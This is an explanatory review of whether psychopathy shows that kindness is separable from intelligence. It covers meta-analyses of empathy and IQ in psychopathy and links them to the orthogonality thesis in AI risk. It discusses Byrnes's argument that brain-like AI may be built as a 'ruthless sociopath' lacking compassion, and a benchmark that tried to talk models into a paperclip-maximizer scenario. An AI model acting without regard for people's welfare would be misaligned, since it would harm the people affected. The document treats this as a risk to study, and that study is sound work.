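# Psychopathy and human variation in empathy as evidence that kindness is separable from intelligence

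## What is the argument from psychopathy, and what does "separable" mean?

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that combines callousness, lack of remorse and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behavior. Some people with these traits still reason well, plan well and read others accurately. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence treat such people as evidence on the old philosophical question of whether a mind that is good at reaching its goals must also care about others. They reason that if some humans can be capable without caring about others, a machine could be too.

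Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical future AI built on brain-like learning algorithms, argues that because high-functioning sociopaths exist, a brain-like algorithm can run on computer chips without any inherent motive toward compassion or friendship. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, a reply to a pseudonymous blogger, he calls such people "something close to an existence proof" that highly intelligent, competent agents can lack any innate drive toward friendship, compassion or connection. His examples are Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and an unnamed acquaintance who rose to head research at a major university. He offers no clinical assessment of either. The qualifier "something close to" matters because he thinks high-functioning sociopaths do have some social instincts, though very different ones from other people's.

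Byrnes concedes that sociopaths tend to be bad at certain things, such as tolerating tedious work that would serve their own long-term plans. He guesses, though he says he can't prove it, that this weakness and their lack of guilt have a single cause in the brain, and that neither depends on the other. But if one cause usually produces both, the human cases don't show that compassion can be removed without affecting anything else, though they may still show that capable minds can have little compassion.

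Byrnes also argues that a mind without compassion would be strictly easier to build than a kind one. In his picture of the brain, an estimated 96% by volume starts out useless and learns from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem don't learn in this way, and they supply the rewards that steer the rest. Some of those rewards, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for general intelligence. Byrnes thinks social instincts are not, and nobody yet knows how to write them as code, so a programmer who leaves them out has less to do. The existence of sociopaths does little to support this claim, since most people care about somebody, and a reader who looked only at humans might guess that minds are normally kind.

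### The terms

Kindness here means caring about another's welfare for its own sake, enough to act when one expects no gain. This excludes a lot of decent behaviour that people expect to gain from. Byrnes points out that companies cooperate all the time through contracts, escrow and audited accounts, though no company cares about another's profits as an end in itself. Cooperation is therefore poor evidence of kindness.

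Two kinds of empathy are closely related to kindness. Affective empathy, which twin researchers also call emotional empathy, is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, whether or not one cares; a con artist needs a lot of it. Neither guarantees kindness, since a person can feel a stranger's distress keenly and leave the room instead of helping. A 2016 review by Strauss and colleagues, which the forum essay *Not Just for Therapy Chatbots* summarises, found five components in published definitions of compassion, including recognising suffering, resonating with it emotionally and wanting to relieve it. Only wanting to relieve suffering is kindness in the sense used here.

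Forum writers often say "sociopathy" where researchers say "psychopathy", and Byrnes treats the two words as synonyms. Clearer Thinking's guide to the subject notes that both are ambiguous. Both are also closely related to the formal diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder.

The standard research tool for measuring psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. A rater uses an interview and the person's file to score 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually take 30 as the cut-off. The items fall mainly into two factors, each with two facets. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) describes factor 1 as covering an interpersonal facet (deceit, manipulation) and an affective facet (callousness, lack of empathy or remorse), and factor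 2 as covering behaviour. The checklist divides factor 2 into a lifestyle facet (impulsivity, irresponsibility) and an antisocial facet (delinquency, crime).

The affective facet has four items, worth at most 8 of the 40 points, so in theory someone could pass the cut-off while scoring zero on all of them. This is unlikely in practice because scores on the facets tend to rise together, but a high total is still an imprecise measure of a lack of kindness. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the psychologist Abigail Marsh makes the related point that any of three components of psychopathy can drive antisocial behaviour: a bold, dominant personality; low empathy and compassion; or disinhibition.

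In children and adolescents, researchers call low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling "callous-unemotional traits". The term in the diagnostic manual DSM-5 is "limited prosocial emotions".

"Intelligence" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Psychologists use it to mean general intelligence, which is whatever performance on varied mental tests has in common and is usually reported as IQ, while writers on AI risk use it to mean effectiveness at reaching goals. A person with a high IQ who ruins every plan on impulse is intelligent in the psychologists' sense but rather unintelligent in the other, and the two could easily differ in people with psychopathy.

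### Four claims that writers run together

"Kindness is separable from intelligence" can mean at least four things:

1. *Possibility*: a capable mind without kindness can exist.
2. *Independence*: kindness and intelligence vary independently among people, so that knowing how clever someone is gives no clue to how kind they are.
3. *Separate mechanisms*: kindness and intelligence rest on different machinery.
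4. *Default*: a mind lacks kindness unless something adds it.

Some of the confusion comes from the original statement of the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) proposed that intelligence and final goals are axes along which possible agents "can freely vary", so that an agent could be as clever or as dim as you like and still pursue almost any ultimate aim. "Freely vary" sounds like a claim that the two are independent, but the rest of the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) drops the talk of free variation and defends only the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist.

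One sound case is enough to show that intelligence without kindness is possible. Armstrong had already argued from human cases that if a single person has ever had a goal, however strange or pathological, then people able to build human-level AI could build one with the same goal. Psychopathy bears most directly on this claim of possibility, which requires only that some people are clearly capable and clearly without kindness. It doesn't matter how rare they are or how most people with psychopathy fare.

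A human case of intelligence without kindness shows only that the combination is possible within the human range of ability and in human surroundings. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any given environment, from a weak one, that nearly every pairing is compatible in some environment. A capable person with psychopathy usually lives among people who raised, taught and traded with them, many of whom were kind, so their case is evidence for the weak thesis.

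*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values. This may well be true, but intelligence can require some values without requiring kindness. People with psychopathy want money, status and excitement, as other people do.

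Independence has to be tested differently, by measuring both traits across a broad sample of people. Individual cases can't settle it, since many tall people weigh little even though taller people tend to weigh more. Armstrong lists eminent scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to monstrous (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme), and takes the list as a hint that high intelligence doesn't much affect ethics. But because everyone on the list is clever, it shows only that character varies widely at one level of intelligence, and doesn't show whether the average changes between levels.

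Psychologists look for dissociations, cases in which one capacity is impaired while another is spared, as evidence that the two depend on separate mechanisms. Suppose a car has dead headlamps and a working radio. This is a single dissociation, and it doesn't show that either device has a part of its own, because lamps draw far more current than a radio and a weak battery feeding both would produce the same fault. If a second car has bright lamps and a dead radio, a weak battery can't explain the fault. The two cars together make a double dissociation, and a mechanic who sees both can be fairly confident that each device has some part of its own, although both still run off the battery.

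Some people with psychopathy score well on intelligence tests. Kindness may have its own machinery, or it may require more of some general capacity, so that a slight shortfall affects kindness first. People of low measured intelligence who care warmly about others would supply the reverse case, completing a double dissociation. Even that would be limited evidence, because brains are not tidily divided into parts with separate functions. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* proposes a specific mechanism for kindness, a "compassion / spite circuit" made up of groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The circuit is still hypothetical, but if it exists, it would be good evidence for separate mechanisms.

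Statistical independence also doesn't imply separate mechanisms, or vice versa. Among a thousand cars with sound batteries, lamp brightness and radio volume might show no correlation, even though both depend on the battery. Two devices with no common parts will still tend to work or fail together if some owners look after their cars and others don't.

The default claim is about how minds come to be, so the relevant evidence is a comparison between ways of making them, with and without whatever is supposed to add kindness. Byrnes rejects the idea that all values are equally likely to turn up in an intelligent system. He argues that if nothing in particular about an AI's code or training would lead to kindness as an end in itself, we should expect it not to arise. He calls that a very big "if", but he thinks the condition holds at present for brain-like AI, which is the core of his 2026 case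 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He also draws a more hopeful inference from humans. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that if humans can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AI probably can as well. This is also an argument about possibility, and it is no weaker in form than the argument from sociopaths.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports that the philosopher Peter Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and general learning depend on each other. Dung himself offers psychopaths as possible real-life amoralists, people who understand morality but are not motivated by it. The two arguments are compatible because Railton's concerns shared mechanisms and what to expect of a capable mind by default, while Dung's concerns what can exist. As Dung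 notes, even if Railton is right, a superintelligence without morals is still possible, only less likely.

### Do people expect clever machines to be kind?

Researchers sometimes confuse these claims too. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction plots to study how AI models would behave, tried to talk a model into versions of Bostrom's best-known scenario, in which a superintelligence turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The attempts failed, and the paper treats its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, on the grounds that approaching general intelligence naturally yields common sense. But the behavior of one set of trained models is at best evidence about what usually goes with ability, so it does little to challenge the thesis, which is about what could exist.

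Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), tested whether the public makes the same inference. They ran nine preregistered studies (they filed their plans before collecting data) with 3,895 participants. In a typical study, participants read that experts had rated either an AI, "OmegaAI", or a man, "Tom", as very high or very low in intelligence. They then judged how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the AI or the man would be. In other versions, participants rated the AI or the man before and after a breakthrough that suddenly made it or him far more intelligent.

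People inferred morality from intelligence in both the AI and the man. But "moral" might just mean knowing the rules, which a more intelligent agent could reasonably be better at. The later studies therefore defined intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and split morality into moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgments) and moral motivation (wanting to help, to avoid harm and to be fair). Ratings of competence rose more, but the sudden boost in intelligence also raised ratings of moral motivation, by about 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the man. When 365 people had to state directly what the boost would change, they expected moral motivation to increase by similar amounts in both.

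Participants trusted the AI more when it was described as more intelligent. Greater intelligence made it seem more dangerous in some studies, less dangerous in others, and neither in a few. Myers and Everett suspect that its greater ability made it seem more threatening, while participants' assumption that it had good motives made it seem less threatening. The participants were mainly British and were reacting to short written descriptions, so the results may not apply to other countries or to people using an actual system.

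This leaves open whether the inference is a mistake. Myers and Everett accept that the more capable AI systems now in use tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, a correlation they say is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. They attribute it largely to deliberate safety training. If so, people who trust an AI system because it is intelligent may be roughly right today, but for the wrong reason, and they would have no warning when someone released an equally intelligent system without that training.

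## What do people with psychopathy lack, and what do they keep?

Psychopathy is often said to remove affective empathy and spare cognitive empathy. The idea goes back to Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern concept. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes his "emotion paradox", in which highly psychopathic people understand emotional information well but can't use it to guide their behaviour. This would explain how someone can charm and deceive people without caring about them. It would also strongly support the argument from psychopathy, since such a person would have lost kindness but kept the rest of their social intelligence.

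But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* notes that two recent meta-analyses (studies that pool results from many earlier ones) found deficits in both kinds of empathy. The deficits are also smaller than the word "removes" suggests.

### How large are the deficits?

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) pooled 417 samples with 142,692 people. In 43 of the samples, researchers compared people high in psychopathy with people low in it. The high group averaged 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.40 means that about a third of the high group have more affective empathy than the average member of the low group. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because Campos and colleagues merged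 "high" and "moderate" groups where a study had both, and noisy tests make any difference look smaller. Even so, most people in the high groups probably have some affective empathy, though less than average.

Campos and colleagues also looked at offenders and other antisocial groups, leaving out the highly psychopathic members where the original studies allowed it. These groups showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower on affective empathy after a correction for unpublished results. Campos and colleagues suspect that severely antisocial people have trouble setting aside their own point of view to consider someone else's. If so, some of the poor cognitive empathy that researchers find in prisoners with psychopathy may have little to do with callousness. The contrast is less clear in studies that measure degrees of antisocial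 behaviour, mostly in the general population. In those studies, antisocial behaviour correlates about equally with both kinds of empathy (−.11 and −.12).

The total psychopathy score also hides large differences between traits. Campos and colleagues report these correlations, where −1 would mean that more of the trait always goes with less empathy and 0 that the two are unrelated:

| Trait | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
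|---|---|---|
| Callousness, shallow feeling (affective facet) | −.34 | −.27 |
| Deceit, manipulation (interpersonal facet) | −.25 | −.16 |
| Impulsivity, irresponsibility (lifestyle facet) | −.12 | −.10 |
| Boldness | −.17 | .03 |

Boldness (social confidence and calm under stress) is the only one of these traits with no deficit in cognitive empathy. The PCL-R doesn't measure it directly, and some researchers doubt that it belongs to psychopathy at all. The perceptive charmer of popular accounts may therefore be a bold person who is also callous, rather than a typical case of psychopathy. Manipulative people don't seem to be especially good at reading others. After correction for unpublished results, the correlation between the interpersonal facet, which includes manipulativeness, and cognitive empathy strengthens to −.24, nearly the same as the facet's correlation with affective empathy.

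Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, included only studies of adults and took their empathy scores from a single questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Psychopathy correlated at −.29 with empathic concern, or compassion for someone who suffers, which is the questionnaire's closest scale to kindness. It correlated at −.22 with perspective taking and at −.14 with personal distress, which is becoming upset at the sight of suffering. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy shares about 8% of its variation with empathic concern and 5% with perspective taking. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a later meta-analysis, found a slightly stronger correlation with affective empathy, at −.347 across 11 studies.

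Some of this may be circular, because questionnaires for callous-unemotional traits and for empathy overlap. One of the former includes the statement "I do not care whom I hurt to get what I want", and empathy questionnaires contain much the same idea in reverse. Burghart and Mier accept that this overlap could inflate their results. When raters scored psychopathy with Hare's checklists, factor 1, which covers callousness and manipulation, correlated at only −.02 with empathic concern. But that estimate rests on six results, and its margin of error runs from −.29 to .26, so it is compatible with no link or with one as strong as the overall average. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* reports clearer results from a single large sample. Factor 1 was associated with low empathic concern, and factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of the checklist,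 with low perspective taking, after the researchers adjusted for age, IQ and the other kind of empathy.

Questionnaires also measure only how well or how often people think they read others, not how well they actually do. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) therefore pooled only tests with right and wrong answers. These tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, feel or intend. Across 42 studies and 7,463 participants, people with more psychopathic traits tended to do slightly worse (r = −.126). The deficit was about as large for reading thoughts (−.146) as for reading feelings (−.118). Earlier meta-analyses found larger deficits in schizophrenia (around .5) and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (.21). A 2018 meta-analysis of emotional intelligence by Megías and colleagues similarly found that people with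 more psychopathic traits tended to do worse on tests of understanding and managing emotions.

Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a link as weak as the one they found, and that the typical study had a chance of about 22%. Much of the evidence for "spared" cognitive empathy consists of individual studies that found no link. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, for example, reports no significant relation between PCL-R scores and the ability to read mental states from photographs of eyes. It concludes that psychopathy leaves cognitive empathy intact, but the result is equally consistent with a small deficit.

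Song and colleagues question whether psychopathic manipulation is as skilled as people believe. People high in these traits may rely on crude flattery and stock assumptions about what others want. This is plausible, but a correlation of −.126 is weak enough that many callous people could still read others well, and a con artist needs to succeed only some of the time.

Tests and questionnaires sometimes give different results for the same people. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, psychopathic traits correlated at −.54 with cognitive empathy on a questionnaire but had no significant correlation with it on a test. People with more psychopathic traits had lower affective empathy on both. The questionnaire may be a bad measure of ability. Campos and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Murphy and Lilienfeld that found almost no relation between how well people say they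 read others and how well they do. But people with psychopathic traits may also be accurately reporting that they seldom consider anyone else's point of view, even though they can when a test requires it.

### Why does another person's distress have so little effect?

In the neuroscientist James Blair's account, most children who hurt another child find the victim's crying or frightened face unpleasant, and this makes them hold back. Because the unpleasant feeling repeatedly follows acts such as hitting, they come to associate it with those acts, and eventually the thought of hurting someone is enough to deter them. A child who reacts weakly to distress doesn't hold back in this way and never forms the association. Such a child can still learn that adults punish hitting and work out what other people think and want, but has no reason of their own to avoid harming someone for personal gain.

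Some of the early evidence fits this well. Blair and colleagues reported in 1997 that people with psychopathy sweated less than others in response to pictures of people in distress, but reacted normally to threatening and neutral pictures. In 1996 they had found that 25 people with psychopathy were no worse than 25 without at inferring what characters in stories were thinking. Dolan and Fullam (2004) used stories in which someone unintentionally says something hurtful. Participants with psychopathy recognised and understood the faux pas as well as a matched control group, but were worse at grasping how the other person felt.

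The pooled results are less favourable to Blair's account. It predicts that people with psychopathy will have more trouble with feelings than with thoughts, but Song and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The account also suggests that this group should be worst at recognising fear and sadness, the expressions most closely tied to distress. However, Dawel and colleagues (2012), whose meta-analysis Song and colleagues cite, found that people with psychopathy were worse at recognising emotions in general.

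The psychologist Joseph Newman's "response modulation" account traces psychopathy to attention. When something unexpected appears at the edge of their attention, most people pause, take it in and adjust. Newman's account holds that this interruption tends to fail in people with psychopathy. Once they have fixed on a goal, they process little information unrelated to it, whether or not it concerns another person. This could explain why, in one of Newman's experiments, offenders with psychopathy kept playing a card game for money long after they had begun to lose. Another person's distress is often unrelated to the goal, so on this account they miss it too.

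Suppose a mugger's victim starts to cry. Blair would say the mugger notices the crying but isn't troubled by it, while Newman would say the mugger is intent on the wallet and barely notices the crying. They disagree most clearly about what would happen if someone made the mugger attend to the victim. Newman would expect something like a normal reaction, and Blair would expect a weak one.

Trouble identifying one's own feelings, which psychologists call alexithymia, may make it hard to share other people's. Burghart and Mier found that alexithymia correlates at .21 with psychopathy. But it showed no link with factor 1 on Hare's checklists (−.01), although that estimate is as uncertain as the one for empathic concern. Alexithymia is therefore not a very promising explanation of callousness in particular.

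### Is the capacity absent or unused?

In most brain-imaging studies of empathy in psychopathy, participants only look at pictures of others in pain. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, object that such studies show what people with psychopathy do but not what they are able to do, because the participants aren't asked to try to empathize.

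*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a 2013 experiment by Meffert and colleagues on how people with psychopathy respond to others' pain. Adults with and without psychopathy watched clips of a hand being hurt while in a brain scanner, first without special instructions and then while imagining what the person in the clip was going through. The researchers also had participants undergo the same experiences as the people in the clips, to see which brain areas responded to their own pain. In most people, some of those areas also respond to the pain of others. This response was much weaker in participants with psychopathy than in the control group when they simply watched, but similar when they tried to imagine the other person's experience.

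This is roughly what Newman's account predicts, and other evidence is consistent with it. Arbuckle and Shane (2017) told 22 parolees to increase their concern for people shown in pain in pictures. Activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, including among parolees with high PCL-R scores.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The men saw people in painful and harmless situations and imagined either that it was happening to them or that it was happening to someone else. Men with psychopathy showed a weaker response than the others only when they imagined someone else, which suggests that they can represent their own pain well.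 This result is hard to reconcile with an account based on attention, because the task directed their attention to the other person's pain and their response was still weaker.

The two studies might disagree because of differences in their pictures, instructions or comparison groups, or by chance. Neither could have shown that its participants were kind, since a torturer might also imagine a victim's pain in great detail.

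Drayton and colleagues (2018) tested perspective taking with a task that involves no pain or emotion. A cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls, and participants report how many dots either they or the figure can see. Most people take longer to count the dots they see themselves when the figure sees a different number, which is usually taken as a sign that they register the figure's view automatically. Prisoners high in psychopathy were slowed less, but had no particular trouble when asked to report what the figure could see. *Visual perspective taking neural processing in forensic cases with high density EEG* summarises the result as an ability to represent another's perspective when it serves a goal and ignore it otherwise. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, reports Drayton and colleagues' suggestion that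 ignoring others' perspectives in this way may spare people with psychopathy from processing the emotional consequences of what they do to others.

Newman's account explains this result better than Blair's, since nobody in the task is in distress. But ignoring what a cartoon figure can see is very different from ignoring someone's screams, so the experiment doesn't show that inattention makes people callous. The sample was also small. Drayton and colleagues' comparison on a separate faux pas test included 22 prisoners with psychopathy and 28 without, far fewer than the 388 participants that Song and colleagues recommend.

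On balance, people with psychopathy seem mostly capable of deliberate cognitive empathy but underuse it. The evidence that they also underuse a capacity for affective empathy is much weaker, because it comes from a few conflicting imaging studies. Burghart and Mier discuss the idea that the deficit reflects a lack of motivation: people with psychopathy can feel for others but usually have no goal that calls for it. They note that nobody has yet tested whether the deficit disappears when empathy serves a goal.

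Even if it did, this would make little difference to the claim that a capable mind without kindness is possible. Someone who responds to another's pain only when an experimenter asks, or when there is something to gain, isn't kind in the sense used here. (Whether practice could turn the effort into a habit is a question about treatment.)

Whether Blair or Newman is right matters to the claim that kindness depends on its own mechanisms. If Blair is right, people have a specific reaction to others' distress that can fail while the rest of the mind works normally, which is good evidence for separate mechanisms. Newman's explanation instead places the fault in attention, which every kind of thinking uses. The same fault that makes people overlook a victim's tears would then make them overlook signs that their own plans are going wrong, so callousness would tend to come with a loss of competence.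 Byrnes similarly guesses that a single cause produces both sociopaths' lack of guilt and their poor tolerance for tedious work.

### Do the brain scans and the diagnosis hold up?

Conflicts like the one between Meffert's and Decety's results are common in this field, and reviews have tended to obscure them. Jalava and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared the original studies of brain structure in psychopathy with the reviews that summarise them. The reviews cited null results less often than the original studies reported them, which makes the abnormalities look more consistent than they are.

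Studies of brain activity have a similar problem. Deming and Koenigs pooled the evidence in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (2020) and found that activity in the medial temporal lobe during tasks tended to be higher in people with psychopathy. This region includes the amygdala, which is involved in fear and in responses to other people's distress. Many researchers, including Blair, expect the amygdala to be underactive in psychopathy.

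Defenders of Blair's account can reply that this meta-analysis combined many kinds of task, while the account concerns what happens when people see distress. Strong amygdala activity during other tasks is therefore no evidence against it. They can also reply that the behavioural evidence doesn't depend on scans. Even if the claims about the amygdala were wrong, people with psychopathy would still report less concern for others and sweat less at signs of others' distress. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the psychological account without much of the support it was supposed to get from neuroscience.

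The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, one of Jalava's co-authors, criticises the diagnosis. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that decades of research have failed to confirm the central claims about people given it, including that they lack empathy and conscience.

Parts of the evidence above support him. The checklist's two factors are associated with different deficits, and boldness with a third pattern, which is hard to explain if psychopathy is a single condition. Campos and colleagues conclude that psychopathy isn't a unitary construct. They also cite Boduszek and colleagues, who found that about half of prison inmates had low levels of psychopathy and only 7% had the full range of traits, which is close to the figure for students.

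Hare and his collaborators reply that the facets are correlated and reflect something general they share. A more modest defence would drop the idea that psychopathy is a single condition but keep the traits. Callousness varies among people whether or not it belongs to a syndrome, and it is more strongly linked to low affective empathy than the total psychopathy score is. The link is weaker but still present when researchers measure empathy with tests instead of questionnaires, so overlap between questionnaires can't fully explain it.

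The argument from psychopathy requires only that some people are both callous and capable, whether or not they are diagnosed as psychopaths. But if Larsen is right, a high PCL-R score or a reputation for being a psychopath is poor evidence that someone is both. Writers on AI risk would have to show callousness and ability separately for each person they cite.

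## How closely does kindness track intelligence?

In *The Mask of Sanity*, Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the 16 characteristics of psychopaths. Bate and colleagues quote his view that the psychopath is usually cleverer than average and "of a superior general objective intelligence". Films and novels have since turned this figure into a criminal mastermind, usually illustrated by Hannibal Lecter. If Cleckley was right, callousness goes with higher intelligence, and writers on AI risk should easily find examples of capable people who lack kindness.

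But Cleckley was describing his own patients, and Hare and Craig Neumann have questioned how typical those patients were. A clinician who treats good intelligence as a sign of psychopathy may also fail to diagnose callous people who aren't clever. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021) argues that Cleckley mostly meant a show of intellectual depth, not high ability.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013), an early meta-analysis, tested two theories of how intelligence relates to the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation). According to the "evil genius" theory, clever people tend to exploit others. According to the "compensatory" theory, less clever people manipulate others to make up for what they lack. Across 48 samples, intelligence had no consistent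 relation to any of the three traits, so the results supported neither theory. But the meta-analysis left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children, and much psychopathy research has taken place in prisons.

Two later meta-analyses included these groups and found similar results. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of −.07 between IQ and total psychopathy across 105 results. Michels found −.075 across 152 results from 34,253 people. The two findings are not fully independent, since Michels took some of the studies from an earlier version of the other meta-analysis. A correlation of −.075 means that IQ and psychopathy share about half of one percent of their variation. Cleckley was therefore slightly wrong about the typical case, though people high in psychopathy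 are not noticeably unintelligent either.

### Does lower IQ go with callousness or with impulsiveness?

The two meta-analyses seem to differ on which traits account for the link. Michels connects lower IQ mainly with the impulsive, antisocial factor 2, and finds no link with charm and manipulation. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also find a link with factor 2 (−.09) and none with factor 1 (.01). But when they split factor 1 into its two facets, IQ correlates positively with the interpersonal facet and negatively with the affective facet, which is the closest thing in the checklist to an absence of kindness.

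Their results for tests of verbal and non-verbal ability make the picture more complicated:

| Trait | Full IQ | Verbal | Non-verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit, manipulation (interpersonal facet) | .14 | −.03 | .05 |
| Callousness, shallow feeling (affective facet) | −.16 | −.18 | −.12 |
| Impulsivity, irresponsibility (lifestyle facet) | −.05 | −.19 | −.17 |
| Delinquency, crime (antisocial facet) | −.12 | −.18 | −.20 |
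| Boldness | .15 | .06 | .05 |

The lifestyle row looks odd. A full IQ score combines verbal and non-verbal parts, so a trait that correlates at nearly −.2 with both should not correlate at only −.05 with the whole. This is probably because different studies reported different scores. Each facet's figure also comes from only 6 to 12 correlations, so a few unusual samples can easily shift it.

Callousness, impulsivity and crime all have about the same weak negative correlation with verbal and non-verbal ability. Callousness, the affective facet, differs from the other two only on full IQ. The interpersonal facet is the exception because it correlates positively with full IQ, but this result is fragile. The margin of error runs from .00 to .28, and the correlation disappears on the separate verbal and non-verbal tests. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that charming, manipulative patients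 may have given Cleckley the impression that psychopaths have good intelligence.

Factor 1 as a whole can therefore show no link with IQ partly because its two halves correlate with IQ in opposite directions. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also counted boldness as part of factor 1 when a study used a questionnaire that measures it. Bold people tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests, so this would hide some of the negative link between callousness and IQ.

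Two single-sample studies support a weak link between lower intelligence and callousness. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* reports that only the affective facet of psychopathy's four facets correlated with intelligence, and that the correlation was weak and negative. In *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) used a study that has followed 411 boys from a white working-class area of London since the early 1960s. The boys took tests of vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning at age 8, and 292 had complete data from an interview at 48 that included a short version of Hare's checklist. Boys with lower scores grew up to be slightly more callous, impulsive and antisocial, with standardised effects of roughly −.2, but no more or less manipulative.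 Adjusting for the father's occupation made little difference.

The long interval helps rule out one causal explanation. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues point out that callous and impulsive people might do badly on tests because they miss years of education through truancy, suspension and prison. Most of this happens after the age of 8, so it can't explain much of what Kavish and colleagues found. Their result doesn't show that low ability makes people callous, though, because something earlier, such as genes or early upbringing, could affect both.

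A more mundane explanation is that raters judge callousness largely from an interview. A man who has trouble describing his feelings may come across as shallow or remorseless, while a fluent one can talk convincingly about regret. This would produce a negative link between verbal ability and the affective facet even if clever and less clever people cared equally about others. Nobody has ruled this out, but the affective facet is also negatively related to non-verbal ability, so fluency in the interview probably doesn't fully explain the link.

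Machiavellian people are supposed to be as indifferent to others as people with psychopathy, but more patient. If indifference to others went with low intelligence, Machiavellianism should show some negative correlation with intelligence too. Michels found a correlation of .02 between the two across 15 studies, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is thin, however, and Michels doubts that people who score high on tests of Machiavellianism plan carefully.

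### Could the true link be much stronger?

Michels also obtained the original data from seven studies of 966 offenders and patients. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was around −.1 within most of these data sets, but −.32 when Michels pooled them.

Michels suspects range restriction, which weakens a correlation when a sample covers only a narrow part of the population's range. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it may predict little among professional players because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a study of prisoners who are all fairly high in psychopathy could miss a link that would be obvious across the whole population. Pooling several samples restores some of the range.

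However, the samples would have to be implausibly restricted to explain this gap. Suppose the true correlation is −.32 and each sample is restricted only in psychopathy. By the standard formula, the correlation would fall to −.1 only if psychopathy scores within a typical sample had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on the 40-point checklist, compared with 8 in the pooled data. Offenders' scores usually vary much more than that. For example, the prisoners whom Decety and colleagues scanned had scores ranging from 20 or less to 30 or more. If the samples were also restricted in IQ, that would explain more of the gap, but probably not all of it.

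Pooling can also create a correlation that exists in none of the samples. For example, one study might test teenagers in custody, who have high psychopathy scores and have missed a lot of school, and another might test better-educated adults with low scores. Combining them would produce a strong negative correlation between psychopathy and IQ even if the two were unrelated within each group. Michels's seven studies also used different tests, some of which had to be converted to a common scale, so the samples could differ for that reason too. The pooled figure is therefore best treated as a pessimistic upper estimate. Michels also gives more weight to the meta-analysis of over a hundred studies, and notes that Watts and colleagues (2016) got similar results even after correcting for range restriction.

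Prison samples can also bias the correlation in either direction. If clever people with psychopathy tend to avoid arrest, studies of prisoners will miss them and make psychopathy look more closely tied to low ability than it is. But low ability and high psychopathy both make prison more likely, so a clever prisoner may be there because he is unusually psychopathic, which would hide a negative link between psychopathy and intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found nearly the same correlation in prisons and similar institutions (−.08) as in the community (−.06), so either the two biases are small or they roughly cancel out.

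The correlation varied more by sex than by setting. It was −.19 in samples of women and −.03 in samples of men. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues tentatively suggest that the many studies of male prisoners might hide a link among men. They urge caution until others replicate the difference.

Someone 2 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy scores higher than about 98% of people. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so this person's expected IQ differs from the average by 2 × r × 15 points. That is about 2 points below average with r = −.075 and about 10 points below with r = −.32. For someone equally extreme on the affective facet alone (r = −.16), expected IQ is about 5 points below average.

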